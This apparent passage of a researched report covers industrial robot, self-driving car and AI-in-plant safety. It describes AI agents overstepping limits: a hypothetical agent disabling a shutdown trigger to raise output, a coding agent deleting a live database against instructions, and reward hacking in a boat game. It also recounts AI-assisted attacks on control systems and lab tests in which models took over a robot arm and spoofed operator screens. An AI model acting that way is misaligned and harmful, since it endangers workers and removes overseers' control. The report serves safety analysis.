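The "robot-related" claims in Ohio include more than injuries from a robot hitting someone. About a fifth were for overexertion, such as a strained back from lifting robot parts, and in 202 cases the robot had no power at the time. The reviewers classed three-quarters of the claims as involving collaboration between workers and robots, but this category included tasks such as welding and handling materials, so the figure does not show that three-quarters of the injuries came from the newer robots designed to share a workspace with people.

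### How dangerous is a robot?

Robots accounted for roughly one in 3,000 workplace deaths in the United States around 2017. Layne found nine robot-related deaths in the five years to 2017, or 1.8 a year, while the census recorded 5,147 workplace deaths from all causes in 2017 alone.

American factories had about 260,000 industrial robots in 2017, so 1.8 deaths a year is about seven per million robots. This rate is rough because the death count includes driverless forklifts and other mobile machines, which the robot count excludes. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* counted five million robots in 2025. If the same rate applied worldwide, they would kill about 35 people a year. The real number could be well above or below that, since factories differ in how they guard their machines and train their staff.

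A rate per robot is also a poor measure of the danger to a particular worker, because one robot may run for months in a locked cage while another moves among dozens of people all day. A proper rate would count deaths per hour that people spend within a robot's reach, broken down by task, and would use the same definition of a robot for the deaths and the hours.

Layne's figures include 24 deaths during maintenance and 17 during other work. If maintenance made up 5% of the time that people spent near robots, an hour of it would be about 27 times as dangerous as an hour of other work. If it made up half of the time, it would be only 1.4 times as dangerous. Nobody has measured these hours nationally, so we can't tell which figure is closer to the truth.

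Ohio's yearly robot claims fell by 51% between 2001 and 2020. Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have contributed, but they had no reliable employee counts for many firms, so they could not calculate a rate per worker. The fall could also reflect fewer workers in Ohio's factories, or large employers leaving the state scheme to insure themselves. NIOSH (2023) described traditional robots as having a "good safety record" on the basis of the 41 deaths, which may well be right, but a low count alone is not enough to establish it.

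Better codes would help with counting the injuries and deaths, but not with measuring the hours. Layne reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which runs the census, was considering a separate code for robots. The bureau introduced a revised classification with its 2023 data and advises caution when comparing those data with earlier years, so any new series on robots would be hard to combine with the old one.

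### Two deaths, step by step

The driverless forklift that killed a dock coordinator in Washington State in 2015 restarted by itself when he cleared an obstruction. The Washington State FACE Program's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), a preliminary account by state investigators, gives the sequence in more detail:

1. Long strips of plastic wrap often tore off pallets and stuck to the vehicles' forks, where they could set off the obstacle alarm.
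2. The manufacturer's manual told workers to press the emergency stop before removing anything. The forklift would then have stayed still until somebody reset it by hand.
3. The man probably pulled a strip away without pressing the stop, and the forks came down and crushed him against the wheel cover.
4. A colleague heard noises over the radio and found him slumped over the vehicle, which then started to move again. The colleague ran to it and pressed the emergency stop.

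Employees told the investigators that these plastic strips frequently set off the alarms. Workers who repeatedly clear the same harmless obstruction have a strong incentive to do it quickly, and a warning sign on the vehicle does little to change that. The plant later bought long-handled cutting tools so workers could remove the plastic from a distance, according to Claims Journal. The tools are a better remedy than another reminder because they work even when someone forgets the emergency stop.

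Machine learning seems to have played no part in the accident. The forklift navigated using lasers and reflectors placed around the warehouse, and the investigators describe a fixed rule for stopping and restarting. A camera system trained to recognise people might even have saved the man if it had covered the space under the forks.

Ronald Adams, 63, died in April 2025 at the carmaker Stellantis's Dundee Engine Complex in Michigan, where he had worked for 19 years. He was part of a small crew working on a $150 million overhaul of the plant to prepare it to make new engines and battery trays. The local sheriff's office attributed the accident to a machine malfunction during this work, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

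The World Socialist Web Site (2025), which has campaigned on the case, reports that Adams was doing maintenance on an industrial washer when an automated gantry, an overhead hoist, suddenly started and pinned him against a conveyor. The gantry may have started because the power was on when it should have been off, because someone restarted the machine without knowing he was there, or because of a control fault. Six months later the state's workplace-safety agency was still investigating and had published no cause, so explanations that blamed a particular person or failure were still allegations.

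Neither account mentions learned software, and a gantry that moves engine parts in and out of a washer can run on a fixed program. A "malfunction" could be a faulty switch as easily as a software error. During such work, workers usually cut the power and padlock the switch so that nobody can restart the machine while a person is inside, a procedure called *lockout*. If the gantry moved despite lockout, the cause would be much more surprising than if lockout was not in place.

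Adams's death might not appear in a count like Layne's. Layne's search terms included "driverless" and "laser guided", which fit the forklift, but not "automated" or "gantry", so his method would miss the case unless the official description used the word "robot". The Ohio researchers searched for "automat" and would probably have found it.

### The injuries that robots prevent

These figures measure gross harm, the injuries that robots cause. They don't subtract the injuries that robots prevent by taking over dangerous work, such as lifting heavy parts, welding, and loading presses. Robots could prevent more injuries than they cause even if they kill someone every year.

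*Industrial robots, workers' safety, and health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) estimated this net effect by comparing US local labour markets with more and less exposure to robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a typical difference between places, lowered the yearly injury rate by about 1.2 cases per 100 workers. In a region with 100,000 workers, that would be about 1,200 fewer injuries a year. The 77 severe accidents that Sanders and colleagues found over eight years are very few by comparison, even allowing for the many they missed.

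The same study found that German workers with more exposure to robots had less physically demanding jobs and lower rates of disability. Suresh and colleagues put these declines at 4% and 5%. They also cite research finding that injury rates in developing countries rose in the first years after factories introduced robots, then fell as safety rules improved. Workers who are there when the robots are introduced may therefore benefit little from a long-run reduction in injuries.

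Robots could lower an injury rate by making jobs safer or by eliminating the most dangerous ones. The second would be worse for the workers who lost their jobs. Gihleb and colleagues also found more drug- and alcohol-related deaths and more mental health problems in US counties with greater exposure to robots. Workplace injury records would not capture any of these harms.

A particular machine may also not be safe enough even if robots prevent more injuries than they cause. Driverless vehicles like the forklift may have prevented some injuries, but the same vehicle with a manual restart would probably have prevented nearly all of them and spared the dock coordinator too. For a design decision, it is more useful to compare a machine with the best practical alternative. The average effect of robots matters more when a government is deciding whether to encourage or discourage them.

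Gihleb's study also mostly reflects common injuries. Accidents that destroy a chemical plant are so rare that a few years of ordinary injury data would almost certainly not include one. If automation prevented a thousand sprains and slightly raised the chance of such an accident, this kind of study would show the drop in sprains but not the added risk.

### Humanoid robots

Humanoid robots are too new to appear in any of these datasets, the latest of which ends in 2022. Companies worldwide bought only about 7,000 of them for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to International Federation of Robotics figures reported in DCNews' *Peste cinci milioane de roboți industriali lucrează deja*. Companies bought many of them to generate training data for AI models, not to do useful work. Carmakers testing humanoids typically had fewer than ten. Bank of America expected deliveries of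 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, although a bank's forecast for a new industry deserves some scepticism.

Pressing the emergency stop on a humanoid robot can make it fall, because a two-legged robot needs power to keep adjusting its balance. A falling robot that weighs as much as an adult could injure the person who pressed the button. An ordinary robot arm bolted to the floor doesn't have this problem, because brakes hold it in place when the motors lose power. Leaving a humanoid robot's power on avoids the fall, but its arms and legs can still move, which is dangerous if a faulty controller caused the emergency.

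Contact injuries are the other main concern. In November 2025 a former head of product safety at Figure AI, a US maker of humanoid robots, sued the company after it dismissed him. He alleged that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure disputed his claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. If his account is right, the refrigerator incident was a near miss, because the same blow could have hit a person.

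The main international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, received a major revision in 2025 but does not fully cover robots that can fall over. A separate standard for robots that need active control to stay upright, ISO 25785-1, was still in draft that year. Until a standard is settled, manufacturers have no agreed test to show that their robots fall safely, and factories that buy them have to rely largely on their own risk assessments.

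Humanoids are also more likely than older industrial robots to use learned control, for walking and for handling unfamiliar objects, so their early accidents are especially relevant to AI. But a fall caused by a loose cable would not be an AI failure, and neither would a forklift accident caused by a bad restart rule. A record that contains only "humanoid robot fell on worker" would not show whether learned control was the cause.

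### Self-driving cars

The evidence on self-driving cars is much better, because companies record how far the cars drive and crashes on public roads are hard to hide. It also includes a death in which learned software clearly played a part.

In March 2018 an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her previous positions, which made it harder to predict that she was moving into the car's path.

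Several decisions by Uber's engineers made this perception error fatal. They had not designed the system to expect pedestrians outside a crossing. They had also programmed a one-second delay before emergency action, to avoid braking for false alarms, and had set the car's factory-fitted automatic braking to switch off whenever their own system was driving. The last safeguard was a human operator, who was looking at her phone. The Board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety practices as a contributing factor.

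Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles by then. Human drivers in the United States cause about one death per 90 million miles, so a fleet as safe as the average human driver would have had about a 3% chance of a fatal crash in that distance. This suggests that Uber's cars were more dangerous than average drivers, but it doesn't prove it, because several companies were testing cars and this calculation singles out, after the fact, the one that had a death.

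Since 2021 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report crashes that happen while an automated driving system is in use or within 30 seconds after it was. The rules also cover driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake but need a human to supervise them. In a 2024 investigation, NHTSA linked misuse of one such system, Tesla's Autopilot, to at least 13 fatal crashes, so any total of people killed by "self-driving" cars depends on whether it includes these systems.

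Crash reports alone do not give a crash rate, because the rules do not require companies to report how many miles their vehicles drove. The reports are also only reliable if companies are honest. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by the company Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA and later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

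Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has published the most detailed comparison with human drivers. Its researchers reported in the journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025 on 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year. They compared crashes per mile with estimates for human drivers in the same areas:

| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | 95% confidence interval |
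|---|---|---|
| Suspected serious injury or death | 85% | 39% to 99% |
| Any reported injury, in collisions between vehicles at intersections | 96% | 87% to 99% |

A confidence interval is the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. The interval for serious injuries is wide, including reductions from 40% to 99%, because there were very few such crashes. Both intervals are well above zero, however, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

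The study calls for some caution because Waymo employees wrote it, although it was peer reviewed and the crash data are public. The human benchmark is a larger source of doubt because people do not report every minor crash to the police. The researchers had to adjust for the missing crashes, and an error in that adjustment would change the estimated benefit. Estimates for serious injuries are less affected because the police usually hear about those crashes.

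The comparison counts a crash whether or not the Waymo car was at fault. In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. Leaving out such crashes would require deciding what caused each one, which raises the same difficulties as the Goseong death. Including them treats human and automated drivers alike, as long as the human benchmark also includes crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

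### What a record without deaths can show

Deaths are so rare per mile that even a large fleet may have none for years. A simple calculation called the *rule of three* shows how much reassurance such a record provides. Suppose that each mile carries the same small probability p of a fatal crash, and that the miles are independent. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal crash is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of happening:

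(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is very small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

If vehicles travel n miles without a death, we can say with 95% confidence that their death rate is below about 3/n per mile. This is an upper limit, not a best estimate, and the true rate could be much lower.

The research organisation RAND applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in its 2016 report *Driving to Safety*. Human drivers in the United States had a death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles at the time. To show with 95% confidence that an automated fleet was at least as safe, the fleet would need

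n ≈ 3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100,000,000) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. RAND worked out that 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, because the 3 in the formula becomes roughly 4.7.

By the same formula, a clean record is weak evidence of safety for smaller groups of machines. The robot comparisons below use the rough figure of seven deaths per million industrial robots a year.

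| Hypothetical record with no deaths | 95% upper bound on the death rate | Compared with the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 200 industrial robots for 10 years | 1,500 per million robots a year | About 200 times the industrial robot rate |
| 7,000 humanoids for one year | 430 per million robots a year | About 60 times the industrial robot rate |
| 56.7 million miles of driving | 5.3 per 100 million miles | About 5 times the human rate |
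| 275 million miles of driving | 1.09 per 100 million miles | Equal to the human rate |

Running 200 robots for a decade without a death does not show that they are safe, because robots far more dangerous than average could easily have the same record. Even if every humanoid sold in 2025 had worked for a full year without killing anyone, their underlying death rate could still be dozens of times higher than that of ordinary industrial robots.

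Waymo's study avoids this problem by looking mainly at injuries, which happen often enough to compare. Concluding that deaths are also lower requires the further assumption that fewer injuries mean fewer deaths. This is plausible for crashes between cars, where similar errors lead to both, but less so for rare failures that hardly ever cause minor harm. Waymo reported 127 million driverless miles by September 2025, less than half of RAND's figure of 275 million, but its fleet was growing fast enough that it may since have passed that figure. However, a Waymo vehicle was involved in the fatal San Francisco crash, so the rule of three no longer applies directly to the company's record.

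The rule's assumptions are also less safe for software than for human drivers. A company can update its whole fleet overnight, and the new version may have a different probability of a fatal crash, so miles driven on the old version are weaker evidence about the new one. The miles may not be independent, because every car with the same version has the same faults. A fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles in good weather without a death and then have several in the first heavy snowfall.

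## How could an AI system damage a factory?

A well-designed chemical plant has several separate systems to prevent a bad command from causing an explosion, and most of them contain no AI. More therefore has to go wrong than in a self-driving car, where one software error can be enough to kill someone. In the hypothetical reactor explosion used earlier to compare severity scales, the learned controller would have to fail, and the alarms, operators, automatic shutdown system and pressure relief would normally all have to fail too, or be missing.

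### The layers of plant control

Suppose a reactor normally runs at 150°C. A sensor measures the temperature and sends it to a controller, a small industrial computer that compares it with a target. If the reactor is too hot, the controller opens a valve to let in more cooling water. This loop repeats continuously, and a large plant may have thousands of such loops.

Operators supervise the loops from a control room. Their software displays the measurements and sounds an alarm when one passes a set limit, 155°C in this example. The operators can then change the target, move the valve by hand or stop the process. The sensors, controllers, valves and supervisory software make up the plant's *industrial control system*.

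A *safety instrumented system* works separately from the plant's main control system. Ideally it has its own sensors, computer and valves, and it does nothing until the plant passes a limit. At 158°C it might cut off the supply of raw materials and turn the cooling to maximum, whatever the main controller is doing. Engineers keep it separate so that a fault in the main controller can't disable it.

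The last safeguards are often mechanical. A spring holds a relief valve shut until the pressure in the vessel overcomes it, and a rupture disc is a thin sheet of metal that bursts at a set pressure. Neither needs electricity or software, so a software fault cannot stop either one from opening.

AI has entered some of these layers more than others. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and eight partner agencies, gives examples for each level of a plant:

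| Level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Field devices | Sensors, valves, motors | Supplying data to train models |
| Local controllers | Computers that run one process or machine | Small trained models that spot anomalies or balance loads |
| Local supervision | Operators' screens and alarms | Early warnings of equipment faults |
| Site-wide supervision | Production records and planning | Maintenance predictions, advice to operators |
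| Business networks | Orders, finance, office work | Language models and agents |

Most of these uses produce advice, which causes damage only if someone acts on it. An AI system that controls equipment directly can cause damage without anyone acting on its output, and CISA warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. CISA recommends limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a human is involved in the decisions, and says language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

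Advice can still be dangerous when the harm takes months to appear. CISA's guidance describes a fictional company that wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The only risk it lists for this project is replacing equipment too early. The opposite error, leaving a failing part in place, wastes less money at first but is far more likely to hurt someone.

### A chemical plant under learned control

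The best-documented case of direct AI control is a distillation column at the Yokkaichi plant in Japan, where ENEOS Materials makes synthetic rubber. The column purifies butadiene, one of the raw materials. Conventional controllers ran most of the process, but operators still had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. The operators were trying to keep the column's liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible, and these aims conflicted.

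The control-equipment company Yokogawa supplied a program that learned the task by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a score for the results, and gradually favours actions that score well. Trial and error on a real column could be dangerous, so the engineers built a simulator from plant data and trained the program there. For the next six months, the program only made recommendations, and operators decided whether to enter them.

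The program then controlled the column's valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification. Yokogawa (2022) announced this as a world first. The trial resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and ENEOS Materials formally adopted the program in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reported that the program used 40% less steam than manual control, although this counts only the steam needed to maintain the liquid level. ENEOS Materials said that by 2026 the program had been running for more than four years without problems related to the model.

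"The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials. The engineers kept the existing alarms and interlocks (automatic blocks on unsafe actions). Fixed rules limited what the program could do, and operators could switch it off and return to conventional control.

This account comes from the companies themselves, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. The people involved were also unusually well prepared. Two of the managers who arranged the trial had served together on a committee that wrote guidelines for Japan's industry ministry on AI reliability in plant safety, according to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*. A company that skipped the simulator and the six months of supervised use might have had a different result.

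Four years is also a short record for one column. By the rule of three, four years without a failure gives a 95% upper bound of 3 ÷ 4, or 0.75 failures a year. That is enough to rule out a controller that fails about once a year, but it is almost no evidence about a failure that would happen once in a thousand years.

### Conditions outside the training data

An AI system could damage an industrial plant by misjudging conditions that its training didn't cover, by pursuing its task in a way nobody intended, or by helping an attacker. Attackers have damaged industrial equipment, but nobody has publicly shown that AI was responsible for any of that damage. The other two have happened outside industrial plants, but there seems to be no public record of either happening inside one.

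Unfamiliar conditions are dangerous partly because a chemical process can behave very differently a few degrees outside its normal range. As a rule of thumb, a reaction releases heat about twice as fast for every 10°C rise in temperature. Heat removal increases much more slowly, in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the cooling water. Suppose the water is at 50°C, and full cooling at 150°C can remove twice the heat that the reaction releases. At 170°C, the reaction releases about four times as much heat as it did at 150°C, but full cooling removes only 20% more, so the reactor keeps getting hotter.

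| Reactor temperature | Heat released | Most heat the cooling can remove |
|---|---|---|
| 150°C | 1 | 2.0 |
| 160°C | 2 | 2.2 |
| 170°C | 4 | 2.4 |
| 180°C | 8 | 2.6 |

Above about 162°C, the reaction produces heat faster than full cooling can remove it, so the temperature keeps rising. Engineers call this *thermal runaway*. A controller trained on data between 145°C and 155°C would have no examples of this, because in that range more cooling always stops the temperature from rising.

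An accident could then develop as follows:

1. The company switches to a cheaper raw material that releases 50% more heat. The point of no return falls from about 162°C to about 155°C.
2. The temperature starts to rise. The controller opens the cooling valve by an amount that worked with the old material, which is now too little.
3. The alarm sounds at 155°C. The operators have watched the controller correct hundreds of small deviations, so they wait.
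4. The safety instrumented system cuts off the supply at 158°C. Its engineers chose that limit for the old material, and enough unreacted material remains in the vessel to sustain the runaway.
5. The relief valve opens, but it is too small for the extra gas, and the vessel bursts.

The change of material weakened every layer at once, a common-cause failure. The same change would also have endangered a plant with a conventional controller, and companies normally require a safety review before making it. However, engineers can read a conventional controller's rule and calculate what it will do at 160°C, whereas they usually have to test a learned controller and may not think of testing this combination.

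CISA lists this problem as "model drift", in which a model becomes less accurate as it receives data unlike its training data, and says that changes to a production process can cause it. The ENEOS program handled daily variation in raw material, outdoor temperatures that varied by about 40°C over a year, and modifications to the plant. These results are encouraging for ordinary variation, but a simulator built from plant data is least reliable for conditions the plant has never operated in.

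The closest real accident is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom Uber's test car hit in a situation its engineers had not prepared it for. The lack of a similar case in a chemical plant is only mildly reassuring, because few learned controllers have been running for many years. ENEOS's adoption of one in 2023 was the first of its kind in the world, according to research that Yokogawa cited.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

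Automation can also fail in familiar conditions if its data are wrong. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed this way, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The software involved, called MCAS, followed fixed rules that Boeing's engineers had written and did not use machine learning.

MCAS was meant to push the aircraft's nose down if it pointed too steeply upwards. It relied on only one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time. On both flights that sensor gave false readings, so MCAS pushed the nose down while the aircraft was climbing normally. Each time the pilots pulled it back up, MCAS pushed it down again, until the pilots lost control.

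The aircraft that crashed in Indonesia had developed the same fault on its previous flight. The crew on that flight switched off the motor MCAS was using and landed safely, which made the flight a near miss. The Ethiopian crew also switched off the motor, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the backup wheel by hand. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An off switch may be useless if people reach it too late.

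Software can kill hundreds of people without being intelligent if it has enough control and nothing checks its data, as happened with the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing later changed the software to compare both sensors and limited how often and how strongly it could act. A plant faces the same danger if dirt on a temperature probe makes a hot reactor look cool. A learned controller could make such a fault harder to diagnose, but it could also help if engineers trained it to notice when sensors disagree.

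### Actions that nobody intended

An agent could cause damage even with accurate data and a good model of the plant. Suppose that, in the earlier example of a frontier model told to raise a plant's output, a temperature sensor triggers the automatic shutdown twice a week, and the maintenance crew finds nothing wrong each time. Plants sometimes suspend a shutdown trigger while technicians test a sensor, and the agent has permission to schedule these tests. It schedules one with no end date, so the sensor can no longer shut the plant down.

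Output rises by a few per cent and the managers are pleased. Two months later the reactor actually overheats, and the shutdown system does not respond.

The agent stayed within its permissions and did not aim to hurt anyone. Its instruction covered only output, because a human engineer would have taken safety for granted. But people also disable safeguards that get in the way of production, and several safety systems at the Bhopal plant were out of service when the gas leaked. The best protection is much the same for AI agents and people: suspending a shutdown trigger should require a second person's approval and a fixed end date.

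AI systems have behaved similarly outside factories. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for scoring points rather than for finishing. The program circled in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and outscored human players without completing the race. In July 2025 a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had told it to change nothing. In 2026 AI agents broke into real companies' systems during tests.

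The boat game is the closest example to plant control, because the ENEOS program also learned from a score. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, commented on the project for Yokogawa and called the design of that score the key to reinforcement learning. If the score rewarded only saving steam, it would not train the program to keep the column's liquid at a safe level.

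The accident with the suspended shutdown remains hypothetical. It also requires a company to let the AI agent change the plant's safety settings, which companies can avoid doing. CISA recommends that a plant send data out to AI systems without giving them a permanent connection back in.

### Attacks that caused physical effects

In 2014 Germany's federal information security office, the BSI, reported a cyberattack on a German steel mill. Parts of the control system failed, the operators could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered massive damage. The case shows that a cyberattack can wreck industrial equipment, but the BSI did not name the mill or say how much the damage cost.

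In 2017, malware known as Triton reached the safety instrumented system of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The system detected a fault and shut the plant down, and investigators then found the malware. Nobody was hurt and there was no known damage to equipment. It was still a serious near miss, because a plant can keep running after its safety system has failed unnoticed, which leaves it unprotected in an emergency. There is no sign that AI played a part in the attack.

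Cyberattacks with physical effects have become more common in 2026. Over about six months, attackers disrupted water and wastewater utilities in at least seven US states, causing flooding and loss of pressure, and shut down a British gas-turbine plant for four days, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026). TechRadar's *Hackers are using “evolved” capabilities in AI-generated malware* reports that an attack in July affected 30 community water systems in Minnesota and showed signs of Iranian involvement. Nobody has publicly attributed any of the incidents in Help Net Security's article to AI. AI may not have been involved, or investigators may have been unable to tell, since an attacker who follows a model's advice may leave the same traces as one who works without it.

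### AI-assisted intrusions

The clearest evidence of AI use in a real intrusion comes from a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. In January 2026, an unknown attacker entered the utility's office network and used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work. *AI in the Breach*, an analysis by the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos, is based on more than 350 items recovered from the wider campaign, most of them malicious scripts written by AI. The attacker had shown no earlier interest in industrial equipment, but Claude identified a gateway to the utility's control systems as an important target, and the attacker then tried to get through it.

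The attempt failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control systems. The AI had sped up and guided the attack but had not provided a new method of attacking industrial equipment. OpenAI told Infosecurity Magazine that the attacker had also used one of its models to analyse and summarise stolen material, and that it had banned the accounts (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack*).

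In August 2026, the US National Security Agency and four other agencies warned that attackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of industrial controllers that includes some safety controllers (*Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*, 2026). The agencies judged that the attackers were probably studying their targets and preparing for later disruption. They listed damaged equipment and safety incidents as possible consequences, but did not say that either had occurred.

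Siemens, which makes the controllers, told TechCentral.ie that it had not seen an increase in attacks or found any previously unknown vulnerabilities in its products. The company has a commercial interest in sounding calm, but its statement could be true even if attackers are studying the controllers, because they may do nothing that Siemens would count as an attack.

Laboratory tests have gone further than any confirmed intrusion. In a study published on 6 October 2026, the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton gave two unnamed frontier models access to an isolated copy of a factory network in Virginia. The models achieved all eight of the firm's objectives, and in one test they took control of a robotic arm and moved it. In another run, a model breached the outer defences and was acting inside the control zone just over 16 minutes later. The models needed human approval for any action with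 a physical effect, according to InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026).

Some of the defences worked, at least for a time. One controller initially rejected a command to stop, and in one run a local setting prevented a model from starting a motor remotely. As far as the published descriptions show, no staff tried to remove the models from the system during the test. Moving an arm is a physical effect, but a much smaller one than destroying a production line.

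The security company Frenos tested only how well AI models could plan attacks, in 16,980 trials that used simulated environments and information supplied to the models. The three best commercial models produced workable plans in 89.5% to 92.9% of attempts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. The best openly downloadable model did so in 36.2%. These percentages are not probabilities of a successful attack. Frenos reported that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they didn't have, and that the study did not show them finding targets or carrying out attacks without human direction. Frenos and Booz Allen both sell security services, so they have little reason to understate the threat.

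### Limits on the damage

Gaining access to an industrial machine is easier than knowing how to break it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) compares two attacks on Israeli targets. In one, an intruder destroyed a food producer's refrigeration compressors, and the company's engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. In the other, malware designed to sabotage water plants deleted itself because of a programming error. The article attributes the whole difference in outcome to knowledge of the industrial process, and argues that AI models are starting to supply that knowledge.

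The evidence for this is mixed. The Monterrey case shows that a model can recognise important equipment, but not that it can work out how to destroy it. The malware failed partly because of a coding mistake, which AI models are already good at finding. AI may therefore make attacks more dangerous by helping with ordinary programming before it can substitute for years of experience in a refrigeration plant.

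A faulty agent inside a company may have legitimate access and years of plant data, which most attackers lack. But it isn't trying to cause an explosion, and most wrong commands in a plant spoil a batch or trigger a shutdown. An accident would require an error that pushes the process towards danger while the safeguards are weak. A faulty agent would have to come across that combination by chance or create it as a side effect of its task, whereas an attacker can look for it.

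Mechanical relief devices work against both, within limits. Engineers size them for particular emergencies, and a reaction faster than planned for can overwhelm them. They also protect the vessel more directly than the people nearby. At Bhopal the relief valve opened, and the toxic gas that escaped through it killed thousands. A relief valve may offer no protection for a compressor or a robot arm, whose main danger may not be pressure.

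Manual shutdown depends on people who notice the problem and still know what to do. In the Booz Allen tests, a model was able to change what the operators' screens showed, so a control room might see normal readings while the process overheated. CISA suggests training staff to check AI output against other sensors and their own senses, and warns that workers who rely on AI can lose the skill of running equipment by hand. Some processes also can't be stopped immediately. A blast furnace full of molten iron needs a controlled shutdown, and cutting the power during a runaway reaction may turn off the cooling without stopping the reaction.

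The contents of a plant limit how much harm an accident there can do. A faulty AI agent in a bottling plant could crush a worker or ruin the machinery, but it could not poison a city, because the plant doesn't hold enough toxic material, though a pesticide plant might. Storing less of a dangerous chemical on site reduces the possible death toll whether the mistake comes from an operator, a conventional controller or an AI agent.

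## How do engineers estimate the risk of an industrial accident?

Engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that a plant has never had by breaking the accident into smaller failures that have happened somewhere, such as a stuck valve or a missed alarm, and combining their rates. Engineers usually assume that these failures are independent, but that assumption may not hold if an AI system both controls a process and has a role in its safeguards.

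Safeguards can fail together even when no AI is involved. In December 2005, a gauge stuck while a pipeline was filling a petrol tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London. The tank's alarms relied on the same gauge, so they did not sound. A separate switch should have stopped the flow, but nobody had fitted the padlock needed to hold it in its working position. About 300 tonnes of petrol overflowed before the vapour exploded. Nobody died, partly because it was early on a Sunday morning, but the explosion injured more than 40 people and cost about £1 billion.

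### Fault trees and event trees

An engineer builds a *fault tree* by working backwards from the accident to its possible causes, then to the causes of those, until each branch ends in a failure with a known rate. If any one of several causes is enough, the engineer adds their rates. If several causes must occur at once, the engineer multiplies the rate of one by the probabilities of the others.

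British guidance written after Buncefield, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, works backwards from an overfilled vessel to its possible causes. The level sensor might read low, the outlet valve might stick shut, an automatic trip might close the outlet by mistake, or an operator running the vessel by hand might stop paying attention. Any one of these is enough to overfill the vessel, so if they happened 0.04, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01 times a year, it would overfill 0.1 times a year, or once a decade. The guidance tells engineers to leave safeguards out at this stage, partly so that they also find causes that no safeguard covers.

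An *event tree* starts from the first failure and branches on whether each safeguard works. Suppose a reactor has a dangerous upset 0.1 times a year. The operator's response to the alarm fails one time in 10, and the safety instrumented system, a separate system that shuts the plant down, fails one time in 100.

| Branch | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| The operator corrects the upset | 0.1 × 0.9 | 0.09 |
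| The operator fails and the safety system shuts the plant down | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.99 | 0.0099 |
| Both fail and the reactor explodes | 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The plant would have an emergency shutdown about once a century and an explosion once in 10,000 years.

*Layer-of-protection analysis* is a shortcut that calculates only the last branch. Engineers multiply the rate of the upset by each safeguard's failure probability, often rounded to a power of ten, and compare the result with a target. If the company's target were one explosion in 100,000 years, this plant would need another safeguard or a safety system ten times as reliable.

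The numbers in the example are close to the limits in BS EN 61511, the British edition of the main international standard for safety systems in process plants. A company can't claim that an ordinary control system has fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures an hour, or about 0.09 a year, even if its own records show a lower rate. It also can't claim that an alarm run by that system reduces the risk more than tenfold. A safety system that fails one time in 100 is on the border between the two lowest of the standard's four *safety integrity levels*, which grade reliability.

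### When AI links the safeguards

Multiplying the three numbers is correct only if each probability already takes the earlier failures into account. The full formula is

accident rate = upset rate × P(alarm response fails, given the upset) × P(safety system fails, given both)

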